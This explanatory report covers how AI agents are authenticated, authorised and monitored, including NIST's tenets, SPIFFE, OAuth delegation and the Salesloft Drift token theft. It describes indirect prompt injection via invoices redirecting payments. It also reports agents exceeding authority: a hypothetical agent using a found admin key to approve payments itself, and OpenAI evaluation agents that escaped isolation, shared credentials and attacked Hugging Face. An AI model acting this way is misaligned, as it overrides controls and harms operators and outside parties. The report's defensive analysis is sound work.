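# Industry frameworks for authenticating and monitoring AI agents, and how they hold up against adaptive threats

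## What agent authentication and monitoring are meant to do, and against whom

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing and carrying out actions with tools, such as a mailbox, a database, a web browser or a bank's payment interface. Agent authentication is how the owners of those systems establish which agent is sending a request and whose authority it carries. Agent monitoring is the use of records and checks to find out what the agent did with that authority. Both developed from identity and access management, the branch of computer security that covers creating accounts for people and programs, limiting what those accounts can do, and closing them.

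Companies seem to have deployed agents faster than they have adapted these methods, though most of the figures come from firms that sell products to fix the problem. SailPoint, an identity-software vendor, found that 79% of enterprises run agents in production and 2% have identity controls designed for them, according to Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026). The same research found that 24% of enterprises govern "agentic security", so the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a control. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) describes a survey by Okta, another vendor, in which more than three-quarters of North American developers and senior leaders said their companies were running or building agents. Only 22.1% of those companies were moving at the speed they intended. Respondents blamed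 identity systems that cannot support agents and a shortage of engineers.

### How an agent works

Suppose a company runs an invoice agent for Alice, an employee in its accounts department. Suppliers e-mail their invoices, and the agent reads and pays them. Alice is the agent's principal, the person for whom it acts. A week's work goes roughly like this:

1. Alice tells the agent to pay the invoices that have arrived from suppliers already on the company's books.
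2. The agent's program sends her instruction to a language model, together with a list of the tools on offer.
3. The model replies with a request to open the mailbox. The model itself can open nothing. The program carries out the request and presents a credential, which is data that proves an identity or a permission, to the mail service.
4. The mail service returns an invoice. The program adds its text to everything the model has read so far and calls the model again.
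5. The model asks for the supplier's record in the accounting system, and then for a payment. The program sends the payment order to the bank with another credential.
6. The bank accepts or refuses, the program passes the result to the model, and the loop runs until no invoices remain.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes agents in much the same way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes instructions, fetches further context, processes it, may act, and returns a response, using more tools and data as often as the task requires.

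The mail service, the accounting system and the bank are receiving services, meaning that each must decide whether to accept a request based only on the request and the credential. The bank, for example, cannot see Alice's instruction or the invoice that led to the payment. Alice's instruction and the supplier's invoice both reach the model as text. The program can label one as an order and the other as data, but the model may still treat a sentence in the invoice as an order.

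### Four separate questions

An identifier names an agent, and authentication proves that the agent is the one named. How to assign identifiers is still unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether it should belong to hardware, a program or an organisation.

Whom an agent acts for depends on delegation, the passing of limited authority from a principal to an agent or from one agent to another. The invoice agent may prove its identity and still lack the authority to act for Alice.

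To decide whether an agent may take an action, the receiving service compares the request with the credential's scope, the set of actions the credential permits. Security engineers try to grant the least privilege a job needs. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can do that when nobody can fully predict at deployment what the agent will do. They also point out that an agent may combine data from several sources into an answer that its user has no right to see.

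An audit log is meant to show afterwards what an agent did. It is a lasting record of who did what, when and with which authority. In payments and health care, the log also has to support non-repudiation, meaning that a party who authorised an action cannot plausibly deny it later.

The easiest way to set up an invoice agent is to give it Alice's password, but then the four questions can't be answered separately. The bank's records show only that Alice logged in, ordered a payment and had permission to make it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, calls this a common pattern among individuals and enterprises. It recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them.

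Other shortcuts leave other questions unanswered. A static API key, a fixed string that opens a programming interface, shows that a request is allowed but not who sent it. Even a well-authenticated agent can pay the wrong supplier. Good answers to all four questions still don't establish whether Alice wanted this particular payment. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, raised that problem at the Authenticate 2026 conference, describing agents that can show a valid login although nobody has verified the specific intent behind the action. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports his proposal to ask for proof that an agent cannot supply, such as a live face. His company sells face verification, and the article itself calls the method "far from a silver bullet".

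### Four threats

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack in response. Threats differ in what an attacker can study and change.

**A thief with a stolen credential.** Many agents carry API keys or bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and NIST warns that people often leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who copies the invoice agent's payment token can send orders to the bank from another machine without interacting with the language model. The thief adapts mainly by switching to another kind of credential when one becomes hard to steal or reuse. SailPoint predicts that in 2027 passkeys, the cryptographic logins that replace passwords, will account for more than 45% of human logins, and that criminals will turn to API keys and machine secrets instead. A thief may also learn what the agent normally does and make the fraudulent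 orders resemble it.

**An outsider can hijack a legitimate agent.** Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the agent. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it where the agent will find it, such as in an e-mailed invoice. Suppose a fraudster's invoice contains text that leads the model to redirect a payment. The bank has no reason to refuse, because the agent is the real one, its credential is genuine and Alice did delegate authority to it. Engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Booth and colleagues ask separately what prevents prompt injection and what limits the damage afterward. Authentication does very little to prevent it, because the agent can prove its identity just as well after the hijack as before. Narrowing the credential's scope does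 help limit the damage. For example, a credential that can pay only accounts already on file is of little use to a fraudster with a new account.

This attacker adapts by sending the company another e-mail with different wording. Anyone who can e-mail the company can do this, each attempt takes almost no time or money, and one success may be enough. A defence that stops a fixed set of known injections may therefore do much worse against someone who keeps rewriting the attack.

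**A customer may misuse a legitimate account.** Suppose the supplier of the invoice agent also rents it to a fraudster, who uses it to send forged invoices to other firms. The supplier can correctly establish which agent is acting, for whom, and that the customer's plan allows it to send e-mail, but the use is still criminal. The supplier therefore has to rely mainly on monitoring, along with whatever ties the account to a person. That tie can be weak. At Authenticate 2026, Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove pointed out that credit cards are not strongly bound to an identity.

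Other businesses encounter the same customer from the outside. In comments to NIST that appear in Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions ask for reliable ways to distinguish people, agents with real authority from a person, and malicious bots. They note that existing bot detection mostly aims to block automation and cannot validate trusted delegation. They propose binding each agent to the human who authorised it, which would expose an impostor. This would do less to stop a fraudster whose agent really is working for him, though it would give investigators a name. An abusive customer also learns from each refusal or ban. He can reword the request, split a job among several accounts so that no single record shows all of it, or return under another name.

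**An agent that exceeds its authority unprompted.** Say the bank refuses a payment because Alice's manager has not approved it, and the agent finds an administrator's key in a shared folder and approves the invoice itself. Nobody stole anything beforehand and nobody planted an instruction. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave this kind of event a definition on 16 October 2026, in a list of voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets it out. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action, so the consequences of a prompt injection fall outside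 the definition. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. An SI agent is an AI agent.)

The best-known case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* summarises an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up an unauthorised channel between them, and around 700 later joined the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials, shared access information and exploited vulnerabilities to get beyond the evaluation environment. Because these agents also stole credentials, the case shows how easily these categories overlap.

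It was one of many such cases. An executive of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. He says about half reached an outside party, and his own tally of incidents exceeds 80. All the disclosed accounts concern training or evaluation, where laboratories set highly capable models difficult tasks. Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on operational failures, including connecting test machines to the live internet while telling the models that they were in an offline simulation. The disclosures show that the threat is real, but they are little help in estimating how often an accounts department should expect unauthorised actions.

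"Adaptive" applies more loosely to such an agent. A program built to complete tasks can meet a refusal and try another route, even if defeating the defence is not its goal, and the effect on the defender is similar. NIST says that even tightly limited agents may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up orphaned credentials, which no longer have an owner. The October practices tell organisations to assume, when building controls, that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

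A stolen token, a hijacked agent and an overreaching agent can leave nearly the same trace at the bank, a valid credential attached to a payment that Alice did not want. An investigator needs records from elsewhere to tell them apart, showing which machine sent the order, what text the agent had read, and what commands the model sent to the program.

### Who writes the frameworks

Several kinds of organisation publish documents that people loosely call frameworks or standards. They differ in what they ask of anyone.

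| Who | What they produce | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Guidance, from concept papers to detailed practice guides | Voluntary for private companies |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Technical standards for the internet, which begin as drafts | Voluntary, though products must follow them to work together |
| OpenID Foundation | Technical specifications for login and authorisation, and white papers | Voluntary, in the same way |
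| OWASP, a non-profit software-security community | Guidance, including ranked lists of risks | Voluntary |
| Identity vendors | Products, surveys and comments on other bodies' drafts | Terms of the customer's contract |
| Cloud providers | Identity and logging services for programs on their platforms | Terms of the customer's contract |
| AI laboratories | Agents, safeguards and connection protocols | Terms of use, or voluntary adoption |

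Binding rules come from legislatures and regulators, not from these bodies, and the ones that apply to agents today often predate agents. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, said at Authenticate 2026 that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. SailPoint expects a mandatory US governance standard for autonomous agents to emerge, but this is one vendor's forecast.

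Technical standards are more developed for ordinary software than for agents. OAuth 2.0, the IETF's standard for granting a program limited access to an account, was in wide use long before language models could operate tools. The Model Context Protocol, from the AI laboratory Anthropic, gives agents a uniform way to reach tools and data and relies on OAuth for authorisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper from October 2025, judged that existing frameworks handle simple agent scenarios but listed scalable access control and delegated authority among the longer-term problems. In March 2026, a group at the foundation responded to a separate NIST request and attributed the difficulty to a mismatch between the finely detailed results that users and agents expect and an identity infrastructure that is still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

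Guidance and products already exist. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry document, reached version 1.0 in March. In November the Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026) listed 16 tools for giving agents their own limited access, 14 of them commercial or cloud services. Inclusion in this directory does not show that a tool can withstand an attack.

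### NIST's ten tenets

NIST works on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial technology. The February 2026 concept paper, an early step, proposed a project and invited comments until 2 April on use cases, identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection. Galluzzo has said that standards are normally much more mature before the centre begins this sort of work, which is why the paper included so many questions. He estimated that around 650 responses came by e-mail, most with dozens of pages attached.

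Galluzzo says more respondents want to extend existing standards than want new foundations. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now takes feedback continuously instead of during a fixed comment period. The August blog post drew on the same responses to criticise shared passwords, long-lived keys, overly broad permissions, agents that run under an employee's local account, and too much reliance on human approval.

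Then, on 27 October 2026, came Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE as co-authors. The post has ten tenets, for enterprise and consumer uses alike. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses them into a shorter set of requirements, given here with what each would mean for the invoice agent:

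- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for. The bank's log names both the invoice agent and Alice.
- The identity leads back to whoever launched the agent, even if a colleague in the IT department started it on Alice's behalf.
- Access is minimal. The agent can pay suppliers on file and cannot add new ones.
- Access is temporary, so that the payment credential expires when the week's invoices are done.
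- The company can revoke access before it expires.
- People step in when the stakes rise. A payment far above the usual size waits for Alice.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try. The payment limit sits outside the language model, where the text of an invoice cannot change it.
- A tamper-evident trail, which the agent cannot alter, records its actions.

NIST intends the tenets to work together. Stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. A decision is deterministic if the same request under the same rule always gets the same answer, which nobody can guarantee of a language model. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". How strictly an organisation applies the tenets should depend on the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can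 access.

The tenets cover the four threats unevenly. Biometric Update lists their targets as impersonation, privilege creep, stolen credentials and prompt injection, which covers the thief and the hijacker well and the overreaching agent in part, but leaves out the abusive customer. A fraudster's agent could have its own identity, a short-lived credential and a perfect audit trail, and still send forged invoices. The requirement to involve people is also weakened by what NIST itself described in August as consent fatigue, in which users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading.

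The October incident practices might have filled some of the gap for overreaching agents. The Mitiga executive complains that they list four layers to monitor (the model, the program around it, the host machine and the network) but omit identity, meaning the tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. His company has a commercial interest in incident response, but the objection looks fair for a company like Alice's employer, which may have no access to the model but can still read the logs of its own mail and accounting systems.

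NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and the project is meant to close that gap. The tenets will guide demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, and the final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, with example systems, build details and lessons from the laboratory. The consumer demonstrations are an addition, since the concept paper had limited the first phase to agents inside enterprises and postponed work on external agents from untrusted sources. NIST says a business has little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to distinguish the agent from a human. The outcomes listed in the concept paper do not include a trial against an attacker who adapts.

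## Giving an agent an identity it can prove

The invoice agent runs as an ordinary program. Engineers have long needed ways for programs to identify themselves to one another, because a large company runs thousands of them and they constantly call each other's interfaces. They do this with workload identity, which belongs to a running program rather than to a person or machine. Its best-established open specification is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and the IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is generalising the same ideas.

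Kasselman, Lombardo and four colleagues (2026) apply this work to agents in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They work at Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, and they deliberately propose no new protocol. They treat an agent as another workload and ask which existing standards it needs. Companies have too many non-human identities to issue credentials by hand. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite an analysis of 27 million such identities in companies, which found 144 for every human one.

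### From registration to retirement

Someone in the IT department at Alice's company first enters the invoice agent in a register, under an identifier. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the identity exists because permissions and logs refer to it. A SPIFFE identifier looks much like a web address. It joins the name of a trust domain (the group of systems that rely on the same issuer) to a path such as "accounts/invoice-agent".

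The entry should also name an owner, although the IETF draft doesn't require this. Otsuka and colleagues report that the Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body, recommends an owner of record for every identity a company issues. NIST's tenets are consistent with this advice.

An identifier alone proves nothing, because any program can claim it. The register therefore also lists the features by which to recognise the real agent. In SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, a small background program runs on every host. When a program asks for a credential, SPIRE looks up facts about it:

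- the user account under which it runs
- its service account in Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run packaged software
- the digest of the package it started from, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files
- the details of the cloud machine underneath

SPIRE issues the credential only if the requesting program's account and digest match the register. A malicious program on the same host normally can't get the invoice agent's credential, because its account or digest won't match.

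Kasselman and colleagues call this step posture assessment and leave most of it to the company. One signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a riskier agent might need several, such as evidence from tamper-resistant hardware and a record of where the software came from. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier the credential contains and how long it lasts. But the draft doesn't require any particular check, so two companies can follow it even if one checks its agents far more closely than the other.

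If the checks succeed, the agent has two linked keys, a private one that it keeps to itself and a public one that it can show to anybody. The issuer signs a short document stating that the public key belongs to this identifier until a certain time. The document can be an X.509 certificate, the format that also secures websites, or a signed token. The draft requires an expiry time and recommends a short lifetime, but gives no figure. One of SPIFFE's three formats, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer token, so whoever holds it can use it without a key. A company can therefore use SPIFFE throughout and still have credentials that a thief can copy and use.

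When the agent contacts the accounting system, the two can use mutual TLS, in which each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key before any data flows. But in large networks, a proxy or load balancer often sits between them. The secure connection ends there, so the accounting system no longer has proof of who started the request.

The draft addresses this by having the agent sign the request as well. In one method, the agent signs a small proof token that contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of its credential. In another, it signs parts of the request, including a digest of the contents, so changing a payment amount in transit would invalidate the signature. An eavesdropper might still capture a signed message and resend it, so the recipient has to check the expiry time, the intended recipient and whether it has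 seen the unique number before.

The bank may not support any of this. Kasselman and colleagues allow the agent to exchange its main credential for a secondary one that an older system accepts, but they call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. A static key doesn't identify the sender, usually lasts a long time, and is awkward to replace. If the bank accepts only static keys, the invoice agent will have to use one at the only place where it can move money, even though it has a modern identity inside the company.

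Before a credential expires, the issuer repeats the checks and issues another. SPIFFE also replaces the keys each time. Nobody has to track expiry dates, and a stolen copy soon stops working. The company can also stop an agent by declining to renew its credential, which partly replaces revocation.

Retiring the agent should then be easy, because the company only has to delete its entry and let the last credential expire. But credentials the agent obtained elsewhere may remain valid. An API key at the bank works until someone cancels it, and NIST has warned that agents may pick up orphaned credentials like this.

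Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, runs the whole chain of SPIFFE, the WIMSE additions and OAuth in production. This is evidence that a company can operate such a system, but it gives little indication of how the system fares under attack.

### What a thief gains from each kind of credential

| What the thief copies | What the thief can do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A static API key | Send any request that the key permits, from anywhere | Until someone replaces the key |
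| A bearer token | Send any request within the token's scope, from anywhere | Until the token expires, or longer if the thief can renew it |
| A credential that requires proof of possession | Nothing, without the private key | Not applicable |
| The same credential and its private key | Impersonate the agent from anywhere | Until the credential expires, or longer if the thief can renew it |

If a bearer token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it at a random moment has half an hour on average to use it, which is enough time for software to send many payment orders. Short lifetimes help most when a thief finds the token later, for example in an old log file or a backup. They help much less against someone who copies tokens as the agent receives them.

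Proof of possession protects better against that second thief, who now needs the private key too. Kasselman and colleagues suggest, but don't require, keeping keys in dedicated hardware, which makes them hard to copy. Even with such hardware, an intruder who controls the agent's machine may be able to make it sign requests. But unlike a thief with a static key, he has to stay on the machine, where the company may notice him, and he loses access when the company removes him.

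The 2025 theft of Salesloft Drift tokens illustrates how valuable copied credentials can be. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and OAuth tokens connected it to other services, including Salesforce, where companies store customer records. Salesloft, which runs Drift, confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte.

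The thieves then used the stolen tokens to take data from Salesforce. Google's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), date this activity from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue in Drift and asked customers to reconnect it to Salesforce, which invalidates the existing tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention that tokens had already been stolen. Google issued a public warning on 26 August, 18 days after the earliest known data theft.

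Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data. Google also found that the thieves had targeted tokens for other services connected to Drift. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reported on 29 August that Google had advised customers to treat every such token as compromised.

The thieves used one set of stolen credentials and needed no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. In SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025), Google describes them exporting large volumes of company data and looking mainly for more credentials, such as keys for Amazon's cloud and for the data service Snowflake.

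The chatbot's language model played no part in the attack. Proof of possession would have made the stolen tokens useless without the matching private keys, but Salesloft would presumably have held those keys too, and an intruder inside its systems might have reached them, depending on where they were stored. Shorter-lived access tokens might have helped less than one would hope, because the intruder also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens without going back to the user.

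### Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

A credential can also leak through the language model. A model may repeat anything it has read, and the invoice agent reads text from strangers. If the payment token were part of the model's input, a sentence in an invoice might get the model to copy the token into an e-mail. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials or to those its tools need. The program around the model attaches the payment token instead.

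Some companies keep the credential away from the agent's program too. Otsuka and colleagues describe the token vault, a separate service that holds the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them, called a handle. When the agent presents the handle, the vault either makes the call itself or returns a token that works only for that call. The agent must still prove its identity to the vault, and using a password would bring back the original problem. HashiCorp's Vault, a product for storing secrets, has accepted SPIFFE credentials directly since version 1.21.

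Kasselman and colleagues overstate their rule slightly when they write that it stops the model from "using" credentials. The model can't hold the payment token, but the program uses the token on its behalf when it requests a payment, and a hijacked model will request payments. The rule's protection also depends on which tools the agent has. If the invoice agent could run commands on its own host, it might be able to open the file where the program keeps its credentials. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents found working credentials that no one had given them.

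### Who keeps the register

A company can only register the agents it knows about. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. Another 32% had records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none. Strata, an identity vendor, commissioned the survey.

Several vendors sell registers of this kind. Saviynt manages people, machines and privileged accounts on one platform. RadiantOne matches records from separate identity systems so that agents' accounts aren't scattered across unconnected inventories. Astrix looks for existing accounts used by programs and scores their risk. Otsuka and colleagues observe that these products operate above the credentials and assume there is a trustworthy identity to manage. An agent might therefore be registered to a named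 owner yet log in with a key that five other agents also use.

Larger security companies have been entering the field through acquisitions. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) lists the acquisitions of CyberArk by Palo Alto Networks for $21.1 billion, SGNL by CrowdStrike for $740 million and Astrix by Cisco for $400 million. CyberArk's business is much older than AI agents, so its price is a poor measure of demand for agent identity.

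Okta wants agents to get their permissions from the customer's existing login system. In its *Survey*, a page for software makers, Okta urges them to adopt Cross App Access, a protocol that lets a customer limit an agent to particular tasks and resources. An administrator could then see, change or end an agent's access to every connected application from one screen. But an application that doesn't support the protocol would be outside the administrator's view, and so would an agent with its own API key. Okta bases its advice on a survey of buyers, who named central control most often as a benefit, but it also sells the kind of system that would provide that control.

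A platform that hosts agents for many customers may create and discard agents too quickly for anyone to register each one with every service. Carleton (2026) proposes a solution on behalf of Anthropic in *Workload Authorization Grant*, an individual draft of 3 August that builds on the framework of Kasselman and colleagues. The platform has a separate issuer for each customer. Once a receiving service decides to trust that issuer, new agents need no registration of their own. Each agent has an opaque identifier that the platform never reassigns, so an old log entry cannot refer to a newer agent. The receiving service gives up some control, because it relies on the platform to create agents only for the right people. An intruder who took over the issuer could presumably create as many agents as they liked.

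Agents from different companies may have no shared register. In Google's A2A protocol, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, its skills and the authentication it requires. The operator can sign the card, which ties it to a key and protects it from tampering. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the contents are still the operator's own claims, which no third party confirms.

### How many companies do it

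Writing on this subject repeatedly cites the figures that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% rely on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues quote both. Claw Times attributes the 45.6% figure to a survey by Gravitee. The 21.9% figure very probably comes from the same survey, since Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) gives both under a headline figure that matches Gravitee's.

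Gravitee (2026) sells software for managing agents and paid for the research, which covered 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. Its announcement leaves out both figures and leads with more alarming ones. According to the announcement, nobody actively monitors or secures 47% of agents, which leaves 1.5 million at risk of "going rogue". The 88% in the headline is the share of firms that had experienced or merely suspected a security or privacy incident involving an agent.

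The meaning of the 45.6% figure also changed between the two sources. Intelligibberish reports it as the share of teams that rely on shared keys for authentication between agents. Otsuka and colleagues present it as part of a breakdown of how organisations run agents in general. The share of teams whose agents use a shared key to access a database or a bank could be higher or lower.

*69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* reports that 32% of enterprises give each agent an identity with its own limited permissions, and 69% have agents that share credentials. The numbers appear to come from a June 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, of 107 organisations with more than 100 employees. Even if those 107 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The rise from 21.9% in the earlier survey to 32% is not evidence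 of progress, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

The Cloud Security Alliance found that static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts were the most common ways for agents to log in, and that 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. None of these surveys is strong evidence by itself, but nobody has found a majority of companies giving each agent its own identity. For most companies, the immediate question is whether they can tell their agents apart at all, even without an adaptive attacker.

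### A draft that rests on other drafts

Kasselman and colleagues published their last version as an independent group on 6 July 2026. Later that month, Yaroslav Rosomakho of Zscaler, one of the six, asked the WIMSE working group to take over the document. The IETF's minutes record several expressions of support, at least one from a co-author, Nick Steele of OpenAI. One participant objected that the draft conflated definitions, and another asked whether the group could separate agents from workloads.

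Another participant at the meeting doubted that every agent is a workload, and gave the example of one that has only a client name and a secret. This matters if Alice rents the invoice agent from another firm, because her company cannot inspect the host or the package and has to take the supplier's word that somebody has inspected them.

By 9 September the group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own document, named after the "Agent Identity Management System" that the draft describes. Adoption gives the group control of the text but does not make it a standard, and the standards it builds on are also unfinished. All seven WIMSE documents listed in the IETF's slides for the July meeting were still drafts. One had reached review by an area director, and another was in its last call for comments. According to the minutes, the proof token, which protects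 a request as it passes through proxies, had made no progress since the previous meeting. Its editors hoped to finish it before the next meeting, in San Francisco.

### A genuine program with someone else's instructions

The main limit of these methods, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, is that they authenticate "the container and not the content". Suppose the invoice agent's certificate lasts an hour, and a fraudster's invoice hijacks the agent ten minutes after a renewal. When the certificate is due for renewal fifty minutes later, SPIRE checks the user account, the service account, the package digest and the cloud machine. All four pass because the fraudster only added text to what the model read, so SPIRE issues the hijacked agent a new certificate.

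More elaborate identities narrow this gap but do not close it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a hash of the model's parameters and the software version in the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would detect a swapped model but not a prompt injection, which leaves the parameters unchanged. A company also cannot compute the hash if it rents its model from a laboratory that keeps the parameters secret.

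Renewal could in principle become a useful checkpoint. Kasselman and colleagues include the agent's "operational state" among the signals an issuer may consider, so a company could withhold the next certificate from an agent that had begun to behave strangely. But something else would first have to detect that behaviour, and the draft does not specify what. If the certificate lasted an hour, the fraudster might also have finished before it was due for renewal.

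Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that the security considerations section of the March draft contained only the words "TODO Security". By July it had two short paragraphs, one stating that the security considerations of every standard the draft builds on apply in full, and the other pointing to two more OAuth guides. This is a reasonable start for a document that combines existing standards, since those standards already cover stolen tokens and replayed messages at length. But most of them date from before programs took instructions from the text they were processing. Kasselman and colleagues advise companies to look for confused deputies in their records, but they mention prompt injection only as a way to get a model to disclose credentials, which a fraudster doesn't need to see to redirect Alice's payments.

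## Passing a person's authority to an agent

A certificate can convince the bank that the real invoice agent is calling, but it doesn't show that Alice asked the agent to pay anyone. To show that, most agent frameworks rely on OAuth, the IETF's standard for granting limited access.

### How Alice approves the agent

OAuth adds an authorisation server, a system that issues tokens which receiving services have agreed to accept. Alice's company might use its existing login system for this. When a person delegates to an agent, Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's standard approval sequence, which for the invoice agent would run like this:

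1. The agent opens a page of the authorisation server in Alice's browser, with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. Alice logs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves the list. The agent never sees her password.
3. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
4. The agent presents the code to the server and proves its own identity with its workload credential.
5. The server returns an access token. It typically contains identifiers for Alice and the agent, the service it is meant for, the scopes and an expiry time.
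6. The agent attaches the token to its requests. The receiving service checks the token itself or asks the authorisation server whether it is still valid and what it permits.

An agent can also get a token without Alice's involvement, by proving only its own identity. A nightly job might work this way. The token then contains no person's name, so anyone who wants to know who is responsible has to look up the agent's owner in the company's register.

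### One name in the token or two

An agent can use a token instead of Alice's password to access her bank account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the IETF specification also known as RFC 8693, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the token contains only Alice's identifier, so the bank can't tell the agent from her, although the token may still limit what the agent can do and for how long. Under delegation, the token identifies both Alice and the agent, so the bank can tell that the agent is acting for her.

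A program requests either kind of token by submitting a subject token, which represents Alice. For delegation, it also submits an actor token, which represents the program itself. Even then, whether the new token contains both names depends on the authorisation server's policy. A company that wants the agent to appear in the bank's records therefore has to configure this and check that it worked.

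*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, found that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and recommended explicit delegation instead. It also noted that delegation to a single agent doesn't cover agents that several people share, and found no popular protocol for them. For example, if the invoice agent works for five clerks in a shared chat channel, each with a different payment limit, it is unclear whose authority its token should contain.

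### From Alice to a payment sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent now only reads and checks invoices, and hands each payment to a second agent that deals with the bank. The table shows what the tokens might contain at each hop. "Sub" is the subject, whose authority is being used, and "act" is the actor using it.

| Who sends the request | "sub" | "act" | "scope" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, from her own browser | alice | none | mail.read, mail.send, suppliers.read, suppliers.edit, payments.create, payments.approve |
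| Invoice agent | alice | invoice-agent | mail.read, suppliers.read, payments.create |
| Payment sub-agent | alice | payment-agent, with invoice-agent nested inside it | payments.create |

An ordinary OAuth token has the agent's name in its "client_id" field. RFC 8693 defines the "act" field and the exchange through which the payment sub-agent gets its token. The sub-agent receives the invoice agent's token, submits it to the authorisation server with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token to use at the bank. The server checks the submitted token and the proof, applies the company's policy and issues the token in the last row.

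Each scope list should be a subset of the one before it, which researchers call attenuation. RFC 8693 doesn't require this. It suggests limiting scopes and lifetimes to protect against abuse, but the company's authorisation server has to enforce those limits. A carelessly configured server could give the payment sub-agent all three of the invoice agent's scopes, or even all six of Alice's.

The server should also authenticate the program requesting an exchange. Jones warns that otherwise anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. An optional field, "may_act", helps by naming a party that may become the actor.

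Under RFC 8693, a service that receives a token must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. The nested "act" field records earlier actors, but these are "informational only". If a fraudster hijacks the invoice agent, the company may discover this and tell the bank to distrust that agent. When the payment sub-agent then presents a token with invoice-agent nested inside, the bank can record that fact, but it can't refuse the payment on that basis if it follows the specification.

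The company would therefore have to stop the chain earlier, by having its authorisation server refuse the exchange. Once the server has issued the payment sub-agent's token, cancelling the invoice agent's token may not help, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one.

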